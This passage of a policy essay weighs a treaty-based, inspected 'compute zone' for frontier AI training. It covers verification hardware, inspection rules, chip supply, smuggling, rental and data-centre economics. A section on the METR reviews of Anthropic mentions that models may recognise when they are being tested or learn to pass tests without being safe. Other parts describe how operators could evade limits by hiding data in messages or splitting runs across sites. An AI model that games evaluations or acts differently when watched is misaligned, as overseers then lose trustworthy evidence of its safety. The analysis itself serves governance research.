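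This assumes that the inspectors recognise every bad sample and that the operator has declared all its chips, including those it says are idle. The method is also harder to use on training, because each pod keeps receiving results from the others, and the site must have stored whatever a pod received during a given minute for that minute of work to be repeated. The repeated calculation may also differ slightly from the original, since large clusters do not always add numbers in the same order. Inspectors would have to accept small differences without giving the operator room to hide something in them.

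Harack and colleagues mention other limits. Software can test only rules that programmers can express as operations on data, such as a FLOP ceiling, so it could not test a rule like "no warlike purposes". The scheme also cannot, by itself, verify work in which a model uses outside tools such as the internet. This is a serious gap, because developers now train models to act as agents that browse and run programs. A zone could require the models to practise on a stored copy of the web, but many developers would find that too restrictive. An operator might still be able to smuggle information out inside permitted messages.

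Security may be the hardest requirement. Harack and colleagues write that no civilian AI data centre is thought to be robust against serious attacks by a state skilled in hacking. Every meter and cable that inspectors add gives attackers another possible way in, although the extra scrutiny may also expose weaknesses the company had missed.

### Holding a model until it passes

Harack and colleagues describe another use of encryption that would suit a compute zone. Equipment at the perimeter could encrypt all outgoing data with two keys, one held by the company and the other by the inspectors, so that neither could read a copy alone. The company would get its finished model only after the inspectors had checked the training run and released their key. This would make the weights much less portable, as long as guards also stopped people from carrying out unencrypted drives.

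The inspectors would gain a lot of power over the company. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 100,000 would cost around $3 billion. An inspector from a rival state could keep a model trained for three months on such a cluster off the market by repeatedly asking more questions. A zone's treaty would need a deadline for the inspectors' decision and a neutral party to settle disputes, as Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg provides.

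### The rules in MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement has the most detailed inspection rules of any proposal discussed here, though it is meant to prevent superintelligence rather than govern a shared site. Each state would give a technical body a register of its chip clusters, with locations and, where available, serial numbers, and would update it at least every 90 days. States would announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working until their destruction was certified.

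Before a training run above 10²² FLOP, the developer would have to supply its code and data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They could read the material under supervision but could not remove data or storage devices. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if it saw worrying abilities. If no method could show what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

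These rules would need large changes to work in a zone. The site with 100,000 chips would pass 10²² FLOP in 250 seconds, so nearly every sizeable experiment would need two governments' signatures. The veto would also revive the problem that defeated the Spitsbergen conference of 1914, this time for each run as well as for the governing body. A zone could instead approve a tenant's general programme once and require individual approval only for runs near the ceiling.

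The draft also gives foreign inspectors supervised access to training code, which companies guard closely. Harack and colleagues' method would expose much less, but it depends on equipment that does not exist yet. Scher and colleagues chose human inspectors partly for that reason. They cite an estimate that reliable controls built into chips would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress since the estimate was published in 2024.

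### What arms control suggests about inspectors

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of the Alva Myrdal Centre, compares 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. It reports that states inspect each other in 95 per cent of two-party arrangements, while an organisation supplies the inspectors in 47 per cent of those with more parties. These organisations use remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states that inspect each other.

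The paper concludes that an AI treaty with many members needs its own inspectorate, which would monitor computing continuously and use human visits as a backup. The figures support this only loosely, since they show which inspectors negotiators chose, not which ones caught more cheating. A compute zone would fall between the two groups of treaties. It might have forty members, but its success would depend mainly on whether the United States and China believed the results, and each would probably want its own people there as well as a neutral staff.

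Recruiting inspectors could be difficult. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors of nuclear and chemical sites earn between 80,000 and 130,000 dollars a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn 500,000 to 3 million. The organisation that inspects chemical weapons also limits its staff to seven years' service, so it loses experienced people. Inspection methods would need constant revision too, because AI changes every 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical weapons procedures of 1997 are still largely in use.

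### What engineers have built

Some of the necessary equipment is already available. Data centres use network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable, and recent commercial chips support confidential computing. Nuclear inspectors have long used seals and cameras. Scher and colleagues cite International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) figures of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities.

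Engineers are now trying to combine such parts. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects under way in 2026. Amodo, a hardware company, is building a pilot that records traffic on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and repeats some of the computations. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted verification equipment to racks of H100s in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it. The team controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including failures.

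Lucid's arrangement is the more reassuring of the two because the people testing the equipment want it to fail. But Amodo gave no results for either project, and a few racks hold far fewer than 100,000 chips. A device that works on one rack may slow down a large cluster in which every chip has to wait for the slowest.

Other parts have not been built. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a schematic design for a "Secure Gateway Device" that would capture all the traffic entering and leaving a cluster. The design tries to avoid any processor that both sides must trust, which would remove one of the main obstacles to inspection between rivals. The neutral data centre is also still a proposal, and Harack and colleagues list a realistic plan for one among the subjects that need more research.

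The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert opinion on verification through hardware ranges from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible. The Board considers a simpler reporting system technically feasible. Developers would announce large training runs in advance, and computing providers would check for the announcement before giving them access. The host of a zone could start with this system, since it could refuse to connect the power until a tenant had filed its plans. The host would learn what tenants planned to do but would have little proof of what they then did.

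### What a single zone would make easier

Inspectors could give a few sites in one place far more attention than they can give facilities all over the world. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, or a little over two for each. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a single Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. A zone could afford the same level of staffing, since thirty engineers at a million dollars each a year would cost $30 million annually, about 1 per cent of the price of the chips in the example above.

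A new zone would also begin without any chips, so inspectors could record every chip as it arrived. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, give states 120 days to find and register the clusters they already have, and others would still suspect that a government had left some out on purpose. Harack and colleagues propose a joint test facility for new equipment, because if one side examined the equipment alone, the other would worry that something had been added to it. On an island or a fenced site with one port, deliveries would have to pass through that facility.

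Resident inspectors would also make repairs easier to monitor. Chips fail often, and each replacement gives someone a chance to alter a sealed pod. Harack and colleagues suggest that an inspector be present for such work, which would be slow and expensive if someone had to fly in every time. Builders could also design the halls for inspection from the start, with separate spaces for pods and few cables to the outside.

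The amount of this equipment a zone needed would depend on who used the zone. Harack and colleagues think agreements to pool resources can already be verified, because members of a joint project normally see enough to know that nobody is misusing it. If all the parties trained one model together, they could rely largely on their own staff inside the project. A zone on the Spitsbergen pattern would admit competing companies with separate secrets, and nobody can yet verify agreements of that kind.

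A more modest option, described by Harack and colleagues, is to keep the company's data centre in its own country and put only the neutral data centre in neutral territory. A small state could host the neutral centre under a treaty like the Spitsbergen Treaty. The centre would need far less electricity than a training site, and the great powers would not have to put their main clusters under a foreign government. They would still have to let each other's inspectors into their data centres at home, since the commitments can't be trusted unless both sides have checked the equipment that produces them. Equal access, the part of the 1920 bargain that would appeal most to poorer states, would largely disappear.

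### Training outside the zone

It is much harder to prove that nobody is training secretly at home, or on rented chips in a country that has not joined, than to prove what a known site does. States would need intelligence, electricity data and the controls on chip supply that a broader agreement might bring.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

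Small secret sites would be less of a threat to a zone that permits frontier training than to an agreement that bans it, because they would take much longer to reach the zone's higher ceiling. Under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could complete a forbidden run in a month. If the zone's ceiling were 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same cluster would take about 25 years to reach it, and 10,000 chips would take two and a half.

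That advantage would shrink as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued for three years, developers could match the original model with a twenty-seventh of the computing, and the hidden 10,000 chips would need about 33 days instead of 900. The parties would have to lower the ceiling every year to keep the same level of ability out of reach, while tenants who wanted to stay at the frontier would ask them to raise it.

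### Whether a permitted model is safe

A model can be dangerous even if its training stays below every limit on computing. Scher and colleagues admit that they would rather restrict what a model can do than how much computing it takes, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Inspectors would therefore need to examine the finished model, and recent reviews of the AI company Anthropic show how much outsiders can learn by doing so.

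METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment as of July 2026. (A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend.) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

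The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They could not confirm that Anthropic's training had made the models trustworthy. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

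This judgement was about particular models and might not hold for a more capable one. It also shows how much such judgements depend on access, since someone who had read only the public report would have rated the monitoring more highly. FLOP meters would not have helped answer any of these questions.

Anthropic has since given evaluators more access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports the company's 15 October announcement that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, along with company computers and desks. The company gave up any veto over the publication of their risk analysis. The six staff are much like the resident inspectors a compute zone would need, except that the company invited them.

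METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had greater access for this assessment and could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

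METR's companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Anthropic chose to admit METR, an outside evaluator. Governments in a compute zone would be asking companies to admit a rival's inspectors, and asking other members to accept the conclusions without seeing the evidence. The neutral data centre could ease this problem by running tests on secret material and releasing only the results. That works for questions with a definite answer, such as whether a run exceeded its limit.

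Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" safety is premature, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. A model that passes existing tests may only have learned to do well on them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a related limitation, that the company may underestimate how often its models recognise that they are being tested.

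A zone's treaty could still give inspectors the power to pause a run that looked dangerous, as MIRI's draft does. Inspectors would often have to act on evidence that experts interpret differently, and a company that lost weeks of training would probably suspect the inspectors' governments of wanting to slow down a competitor.

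## Where compute is, how it moves and what gives it value

A coal company on Spitsbergen had to accept Norway's terms or give up the coal, but if inspectors paused an AI company's training run, the company could take its next run to another country. A host has little bargaining power if compute can go elsewhere. How easily it can move depends on where the chips are now, what a data centre costs and what it needs to keep running.

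### Who has the chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates in its collection of studies *Geopolitics of AI* that the United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, including the chips that China makes itself. It uses customs records, which suit the purpose because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, a late step in their manufacture. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new compute rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China's share is about 18 per cent by number of chips, regardless of their speed.

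Single sites show the same gap. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has as much computing capacity as 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. At the speeds assumed earlier, Horinger would take 16 weeks to train the trillion-weight example model, and Colossus 2 eight days. But figures for China are the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats an earlier count of Chinese clusters as a lower bound because that count includes only verified systems.

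Most of the world's AI chips are outside the largest data centres. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, estimates that more than 60 of the largest, some still under construction, account for about 27 per cent of the world's deployed AI compute. Three of them are in China. Epoch AI also thinks most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers. A zone could host all of the largest data centres and still leave most of the world's AI chips outside, though scattered chips are harder to use for one large training run.

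### What a data centre costs

Epoch AI estimates that a data centre typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of power used by its servers. Of this, $30 billion pays for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else, including the building, electrical and cooling equipment, labour and land. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives a lower figure of $38 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre, probably because that gigawatt includes the power used for cooling. Running the site costs another $0.9 billion a year. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, cites a Bank of America estimate that hardware accounts for about 80 per cent of the initial cost.

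Electricity is a small part of the total cost. A site that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, which would cost about $530 million at an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour. Replacing $30 billion of hardware every four years costs $7.5 billion a year, or 14 times as much. The investment firm New Street Research assumes a higher electricity price and still estimates the hardware's yearly depreciation at about seven times the electricity bill.

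So at least two-thirds of the initial investment is in equipment that fits on a lorry and that the company will replace within three to six years anyway. The rest stays on site.

### Shipping chips and building elsewhere

A company that wants to leave a host country can ship its chips out or build its next data centre elsewhere. It can also rent chips in another country, or move a copy of its trained model weights abroad.

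Chips are easy to ship, even when the law forbids it. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Some of the evidence comes from trade statistics. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares the $3.8 billion of server imports that China recorded from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 with the $0.6 billion of exports that Malaysia recorded. Smuggling would explain the gap, but so might differences in how the two customs services classify goods. A tenant in a compute zone could not remove its chips unnoticed if resident inspectors were counting them, but to stop the removal, the host would need a legal reason to hold a company's property.

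Most companies would not bother to move old chips. According to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that pace holds, half of all AI computing power ever sold will always be less than nine months old. A company can therefore leave a host by building its next data centre somewhere else. A zone that held a tenth of the world's compute and then added nothing would hold 1.6 per cent two years later.

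A compute zone would be much more fragile than a mining settlement. The Soviet towns on Svalbard could stagnate for decades and still maintain a Soviet presence, but a compute zone that attracted no new chips for two years would lose most of its importance, even if every tenant stayed.

### Renting chips across a border

A developer that rents chips can move its work to another country without shipping any. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, so such a move may only mean changing suppliers.

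Chinese companies do this on a large scale. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes how Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres to train their latest language models. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, which are also Blackwell chips.

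Tan points out that INF Tech has enough chips to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. If a Blackwell chip does a little over twice the work of an H100, INF Tech would need almost five years to train the trillion-weight model. Tencent's 15,000 chips could train it in about nine months, so renting at that scale is a viable alternative to owning a cluster.

These rentals are legal, even when the chips are in the United States. American export law covers the sale of a chip to a foreign buyer but not its use over the internet. The US Commerce Department could attach conditions to chips sold to foreign data centres, but it has not historically done so. By May 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a revised Remote Access Security Act, which would treat remote use as an export. Tan lists reasons for hesitation. China could retaliate by withholding rare earths, data centres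 in the region might switch to Chinese chips, and American intelligence agencies would lose a possible way to monitor Chinese developers. Cloud providers would also have to identify their real customers, which shell companies and masked internet addresses make difficult.

The arrangement in Indonesia already resembles a compute zone without a treaty. A Chinese company uses American-designed chips in a third country, and no rival's inspectors visit. To attract a Chinese developer, a zone would have to be better than that arrangement. It could offer more chips and protection against a sudden change in American law, but it would also bring meters, a ceiling on training and American inspectors. The zone would become more attractive if Congress closed the rental route.

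Renting can also involve long commitments. Tan reports that many Chinese customers in the region have reserved capacity for five to seven years. A developer with that kind of contract cannot leave in a month, and a host could use the time to negotiate.

### Copying the weights and splitting the run

The finished model is the easiest thing to move. Two terabytes of weights would take about 27 minutes to transfer over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection. In September 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* reported that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

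Coal left Spitsbergen too, but power stations burned it and needed more, so they still depended on the mine. A customer with a copy of a model's weights can run the model for years on ordinary rented chips. The customer would still come back for newer models, which gives the zone some continuing influence, but the host cannot recall a model that has left.

Companies may also be able to divide a single training run between distant sites. During training, chips must exchange corrections to the weights, which for a trillion weights means sending about two terabytes each time. Over a link of one terabit a second, that takes 16 seconds. If, for illustration, the chips took ten seconds to compute each correction, exchanging after every round would make them spend more time waiting than working. If each site instead worked alone for a hundred rounds before exchanging results, waiting would add less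 than 2 per cent to the computing time. But the sites' copies of the model would drift apart between exchanges, so the model may learn less from the same amount of computing.

There is little public evidence that this works at the frontier. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by a data-centre contractor, describes a Chinese network that links 40 cities, began operating in December 2025 and is claimed to be 98 per cent as efficient as a single data centre. A vendor's blog is a weak source for that figure, and even if it is accurate, it doesn't show that a frontier model has been trained on the network. Tan nevertheless warns that foreign customers could spread a frontier run over several clusters to hide its size.

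If splitting a training run across sites becomes easy, it would damage a territorial treaty more than any other way of leaving the zone, because the limit would have to apply to the whole run, wherever its parts took place. A hundred hidden sites with 1,000 chips each would match a cluster of 100,000, and intelligence services might not find sites that small.

### Why a mine accepts terms that a data centre can refuse

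Economists use the word rent for what a resource earns beyond the amount needed to keep it in use. A good coal seam earns rent because of where it is, and the host can take much of that rent before the company would give up the seam. Most of a data centre's value comes from chips, electricity, engineers and software, all of which other places can supply. A data centre may be very profitable, but little of the profit depends on the site.

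A company will join a zone if

*benefits inside − burdens inside > benefits outside − burdens outside.*

The host can therefore impose burdens only up to the difference between what the site is worth inside the zone and what the company could get elsewhere. The figures below are invented, though those for the cluster are loosely based on Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model of a smaller data centre. All the figures cover the whole life of each project, after deducting an ordinary return on investment.

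| Invented figures | Coal seam ($ million) | AI cluster ($ billion) | AI cluster, if the zone has power a year sooner ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value inside, before burdens | 15 | 101 | 106.5 |
| Burdens inside | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Net value inside | 10 | 97 | 102.5 |
| Net value outside | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Most the host could impose | 15 | 1 | 6.5 |
| Company's choice | Joins | Stays out | Joins |

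The coal company cannot mine this seam anywhere else, so it accepts burdens that take a third of the value. The AI company is thousands of times richer, but it rejects burdens of 4 per cent because it can get a value of 100 elsewhere. In the middle column, the zone's only advantage is slightly cheaper power, worth 1, so the host can charge no more than that.

The coal example overstates the commercial value of the real mines, which the two governments kept open mostly because of the islands' location. Chips would not give a host the same lasting hold, because their owners can move them elsewhere.

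The balance of benefits and burdens will also differ between companies. An American developer can buy the best chips at home, so a zone offers it little. A Chinese developer has a much worse alternative, so it might accept heavy burdens for secure access to Nvidia's newest chips. Washington would have to allow the chips into the zone, and Beijing would have to want Chinese companies to use them. Tan reports that Beijing has been pushing its companies towards Chinese chips and responded without enthusiasm when the Trump administration offered to sell Nvidia's H200s.

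A company could rationally refuse an arrangement that its government wanted. If inspection in the zone reassured Washington about Chinese training, the American government and public would benefit, while American companies training there would face delays and lose secrecy. I see no way for a zone to attract frontier training from both the United States and China on commercial terms alone, so at least one government would have to order or pay its companies to come.

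### What holds compute in place

Companies cannot build a frontier data centre wherever they like, at least not soon. This is the best reply to the objection, and the right-hand column of the table depends on it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, or 5.5 per cent of its lifetime value. For a gigawatt, that scales to $5.5 billion, which is the 5.5 added in the table. A host whose power is ready a year sooner could offset the cost of a good deal of inspection.

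Power takes so long because grid connections, transformers and gas turbines are all scarce. In the United States, new power sources that joined the grid in 2023 had waited five years on average, compared with less than two in the early 2000s. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive, and sometimes five. Companies can avoid the grid queue by installing gas turbines on site, but larger turbines take two to three years or more, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, is sold out through 2028. Turbines also suit sites of a few hundred megawatts better than the largest clusters, which need several gigawatts.

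As a result, the time from project approval to running chips varies widely by country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. A company that moved from a zone with Texas-like conditions to one in Germany would lose a year and a half. A spare power connection is therefore the closest thing in AI to a coal seam, because it is tied to a place and companies will pay for it.

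But it does not last as a coal seam does. In the ten-country model, a one-year delay would move the United States from second to fifth, and building a year faster would move India from fifth to second. A treaty meant to last for generations would depend on a shortage of transformers. Delay could also hurt a zone. If negotiations or inspections held up the first chips by a year, the value inside the zone would fall by the 5.5.

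Once a company has built a data centre, it has more to lose by leaving, because on Epoch AI's figures it has spent $14 billion per gigawatt on things it cannot take away. Phillips-Robins and colleagues make a similar argument in favour of hosting, that a government can more easily regulate, inspect and negotiate with a company that has sunk money into its territory. But the company will anticipate this and want firm guarantees before it starts building. The host's power over the company also declines as the building ages, and each time the chips are replaced, the company has a natural opportunity to leave.

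Safety is also tied to a place, and money cannot quickly move it. Before the war with Iran, the Emirates came first in Phillips-Robins and colleagues' ranking. They would fall to sixth if a long conflict added a year's delay, higher building costs and an annual insurance premium of 1 per cent of the investment. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may see data centres as a way to harm rivals. A zone that the great powers had all promised not to attack might therefore have a real advantage over the Gulf, and a smaller one over Texas, if companies and their insurers believed the promise.

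The supply of chips is even more concentrated than the supply of power. TSMC makes almost all the chips used for leading models, according to Stanford HAI (2026), Stanford University's institute for AI research. This makes frontier compute harder to move, since a company that quarrelled with the chip-supplying states could not equip a new site. But the leverage belongs to those states, so a host with land and electricity would have none unless they agreed to help.

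### Duties that follow the chips

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes using that leverage. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, countries could import the most advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified their rules for frontier AI. Such rules would apply in every member state, so a company could not escape them by building a data centre abroad.

The agreement would start with a registry of top chips. As few as six companies would need to report to it, including Nvidia, TSMC and the largest American buyers. The agreement would then add random audits and a chain of custody, which would make the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip. Later chips could include features that confirm the chip's location or shut it down if it lacks approval. Finally, members would withhold new chips from any country that refused to take part. Belfield is thinking particularly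 of a "compute haven", a state that attracts developers with lax rules as a tax haven attracts money.

In the joining condition, the agreement reduces the value of staying outside. If no uncertified country can get new chips, a developer there eventually has nothing to train on, like the coal company with no other seam. Chips go out of date quickly, which makes them hard to stockpile, so a refusal to supply them would soon hurt. The agreement would cover fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips the industry makes, so nearly all other buyers could ignore it.

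Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling, efforts to train with less compute, and attempts to build an independent chip industry. He wrote in 2024 that most assessments found smuggling fairly insignificant. Epoch AI later estimated that smuggled chips provide a third of China's compute, which makes that view hard to maintain for the country that matters most.

His confidence about independent production has held up better. Chinese-made chips have taken more than half of China's own market, but Nvidia's still lead in frontier training (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its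 whole domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. The suppliers' leverage should therefore last several more years, although a single breakthrough in training methods could weaken it sooner.

Belfield also worries about fairness. Critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty object that it divides states into those that may have a dangerous technology and those that may not, and they could object to an agreement restricting chips on the same grounds. The Spitsbergen Treaty, by contrast, offered open membership and equal rights. But its rule on exports, if applied to chips, would let them be re-exported to countries that the chip agreement had cut off.

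The agreement would bind importers far more tightly than suppliers. Nobody could credibly threaten to withhold American-designed chips from the United States, which already has most of the world's AI compute. China might therefore ask why it should accept an agency's inspectors in exchange for chips it is trying to stop needing. A compute zone would at least put both rivals' clusters under the same inspectors, which could make the limits look fairer than chip controls would, although chip controls do more to stop countries from evading the limits. Both approaches would still need the United States to agree to be inspected.

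### Control through the company

A host's authority also competes with that of the country where the operator is headquartered. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 775 data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 per cent of the investment value. Among projects described as being for AI, the American share of the value was 56 per cent. The researchers could confirm a domestic operator for 11 per cent of the value.

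International law lets a state make claims on its own companies wherever they work, and the pre-war plans for Spitsbergen relied on this authority. The United States, through its Cloud Act, and China can both compel their companies to hand over data held abroad. Richardson and colleagues use an estimate that 54 per cent of the world's compute capacity is in the United States. Adding 48 per cent of the remaining 46 per cent, based on their own result, gives the United States a possible legal claim over about 76 per cent of the total.

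That figure is rough because the data end in 2024, investment is an imperfect measure of computing power, and the operators behind 36 per cent of the value are unidentified. Public information about China is also scarce, which probably inflates the American share. Still, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

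A government can have a legal claim over a company without controlling it. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish between the country where a company has its headquarters and the countries where it operates. In their map of the AI supply chain, Switzerland has nine positions through its companies and one on its territory, while Vietnam has one through its companies and four on its territory. They conclude that neither connection is enough to establish government control. When governments make conflicting demands on a company, which one prevails depends on what each can threaten and which one the company would rather disobey.

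Suppose Amazon ran a cluster in a compute zone and rented chips to a Brazilian developer. The host might guarantee the developer equal treatment, but the US government could order Amazon to cut it off, and Amazon has far more to lose in the United States than in the zone. Because the host would not have discriminated, the developer might have no claim under an equality clause modelled on Article 3. Equal access would mean little unless the operators' home governments promised not to interfere with it.

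Washington could also use the same authority to help a zone, by requiring US companies to observe the zone's training limits in every data centre they run, whether in Virginia, Malaysia or on the host's land. That would cover much of the compute that a territorial treaty misses, including many of the chips that foreign developers rent. It would not cover clusters run by Huawei or by Indian or Emirati operators unless their governments imposed the same rule.

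## A draft treaty for a compute zone, tested on five cases

The draft treaty below is hypothetical, and no government or institute has proposed it. It combines the parts of the Spitsbergen Treaty that have worked with arrangements from elsewhere that fill its gaps. In this scenario, the zone has one gigawatt of power on one host state's land, and its tenants include American and Chinese developers.

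| Clause | What the draft provides | Compared with 1920 |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | The host is sovereign and holds every power the treaty does not mention. It may not transfer the land or change the military terms unless all founders consent. | Kept, with the limits written out |
| Equal access | Companies from all parties compete for power under the same rules. Equality also covers their customers, cables, cooling water and transit. | Changed |
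| Permitted uses | Civilian training and research. No armed forces on the site, and no computing done mainly for one. | Changed |
| Inspection | Resident international inspectors, and observers from any party that wants to send them. A neutral data centre tests encrypted records and releases only the results. | New |
| Taxes | Tenants pay only for their allotted power. The money covers inspectors, the host's costs and access for poorer states. | Changed |
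| Technical board | Sets the limits on training. Inspectors first examine every model above 10²⁵ FLOP, and no run may exceed 3 × 10²⁶. | New, apart from the commission on mining rules |
| Property | No court may seize chips over debts unrelated to the zone. | New |
| Disputes | Binding arbitration, with a decision in 14 days if inspectors are holding up a model. | New |
| Exit | States give 24 months' notice and companies six. Inspectors count the chips as they leave. | New |

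The draft gives the host all powers it does not list so that the host can settle matters such as fire codes and burst pipes without calling a conference. Its restrictions on the host cover what a frightened government might concede, as Norway nearly did in 1945 when it offered Moscow joint responsibility for defending Svalbard. Under the 1920 treaty, Norway could not take possession until the mining rules were complete. Similarly, the host would receive no chips until the inspectors had their equipment and the board had set its limits.

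The board would be the hardest part to negotiate, since the 1914 conference broke down over seats on a governing body. It would have 11 members: one each from the host, the United States and China, and eight elected by the other parties. Lowering a limit would take six votes. Raising one would take eight, including those of both Washington and Beijing, so each could veto looser rules but not stricter ones. If the board could not agree, the limits would fall by two-thirds every year, roughly matching the estimated annual fall in the computing needed for a given ability. The ceiling would drop from 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to 10²⁶ after one year, and tenants would then press their governments for a decision. An obvious weakness is that six states without any frontier companies could tighten the rules until every tenant left.

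### Sharing out the power

On Svalbard, equal access meant freedom to set up operations. Norway did not have to provide anyone with a coal seam, and a company that arrived late could look for coal further along the coast. In a compute zone with a fixed supply of electricity, power given to one tenant is unavailable to the others. If the host only declared everyone free to build, the first tenants would take the power, so the rules for dividing it have to treat tenants equally.

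In this example, which uses invented figures, four applicants want a total of 1,600 megawatts, but the zone has 1,000. Each applicant bids a yearly payment per megawatt, on top of its electricity bill, and a panel of experts has scored each project out of 100.

| Applicant | Wants (MW) | Bid per MW ($) | Panel's score | By payment (MW) | By equal shares (MW) | By merit (MW) | Under the draft (MW) |
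|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American developer | 800 | 300,000 | 70 | 800 | 400 | 800 | 400 |
| Chinese developer | 600 | 250,000 | 65 | 200 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| University consortium | 100 | 100,000 | 85 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Group of African governments | 100 | 50,000 | 90 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Allotment by payment is quick and leaves little to argue about, but the two poorer applicants get nothing. It is also the closest to the 1920 treaty, which promised an equal right to spend money.

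With equal shares, each applicant starts with 250 megawatts, and the two small ones return what they do not need. But a developer could get more than its fair share by applying through subsidiaries. If the American developer applied through four, each asking for 200 megawatts, it would get 640 megawatts and the Chinese developer 160. Giving equal shares to states instead would prevent this but leave each with too little power. Forty-four states would get about 23 megawatts each, enough for about 16,000 H100s, which would need a year and a half to train the trillion-weight model used as an example earlier.

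Scientists accept allocation by merit for telescope time, but China would hardly accept it from a panel in this example, where a difference of five points decides who gets 800 megawatts and who gets none. Neither would the United States if the scores were reversed.

The draft combines the methods. It reserves a tenth of the power for states with little compute of their own, lets a panel choose among their projects, and auctions the rest, with no state's companies allowed more than 40 per cent of the zone. In the example, the outcome is the same as under equal shares, except that the tenants in the auction pay for their shares. They would pay $230 million a year, compared with $290 million in a pure auction, so the cap and the reserve reduce revenue by $60 million a year. Four hundred megawatts could run about 286,000 H100s, which would train the example model in a month.

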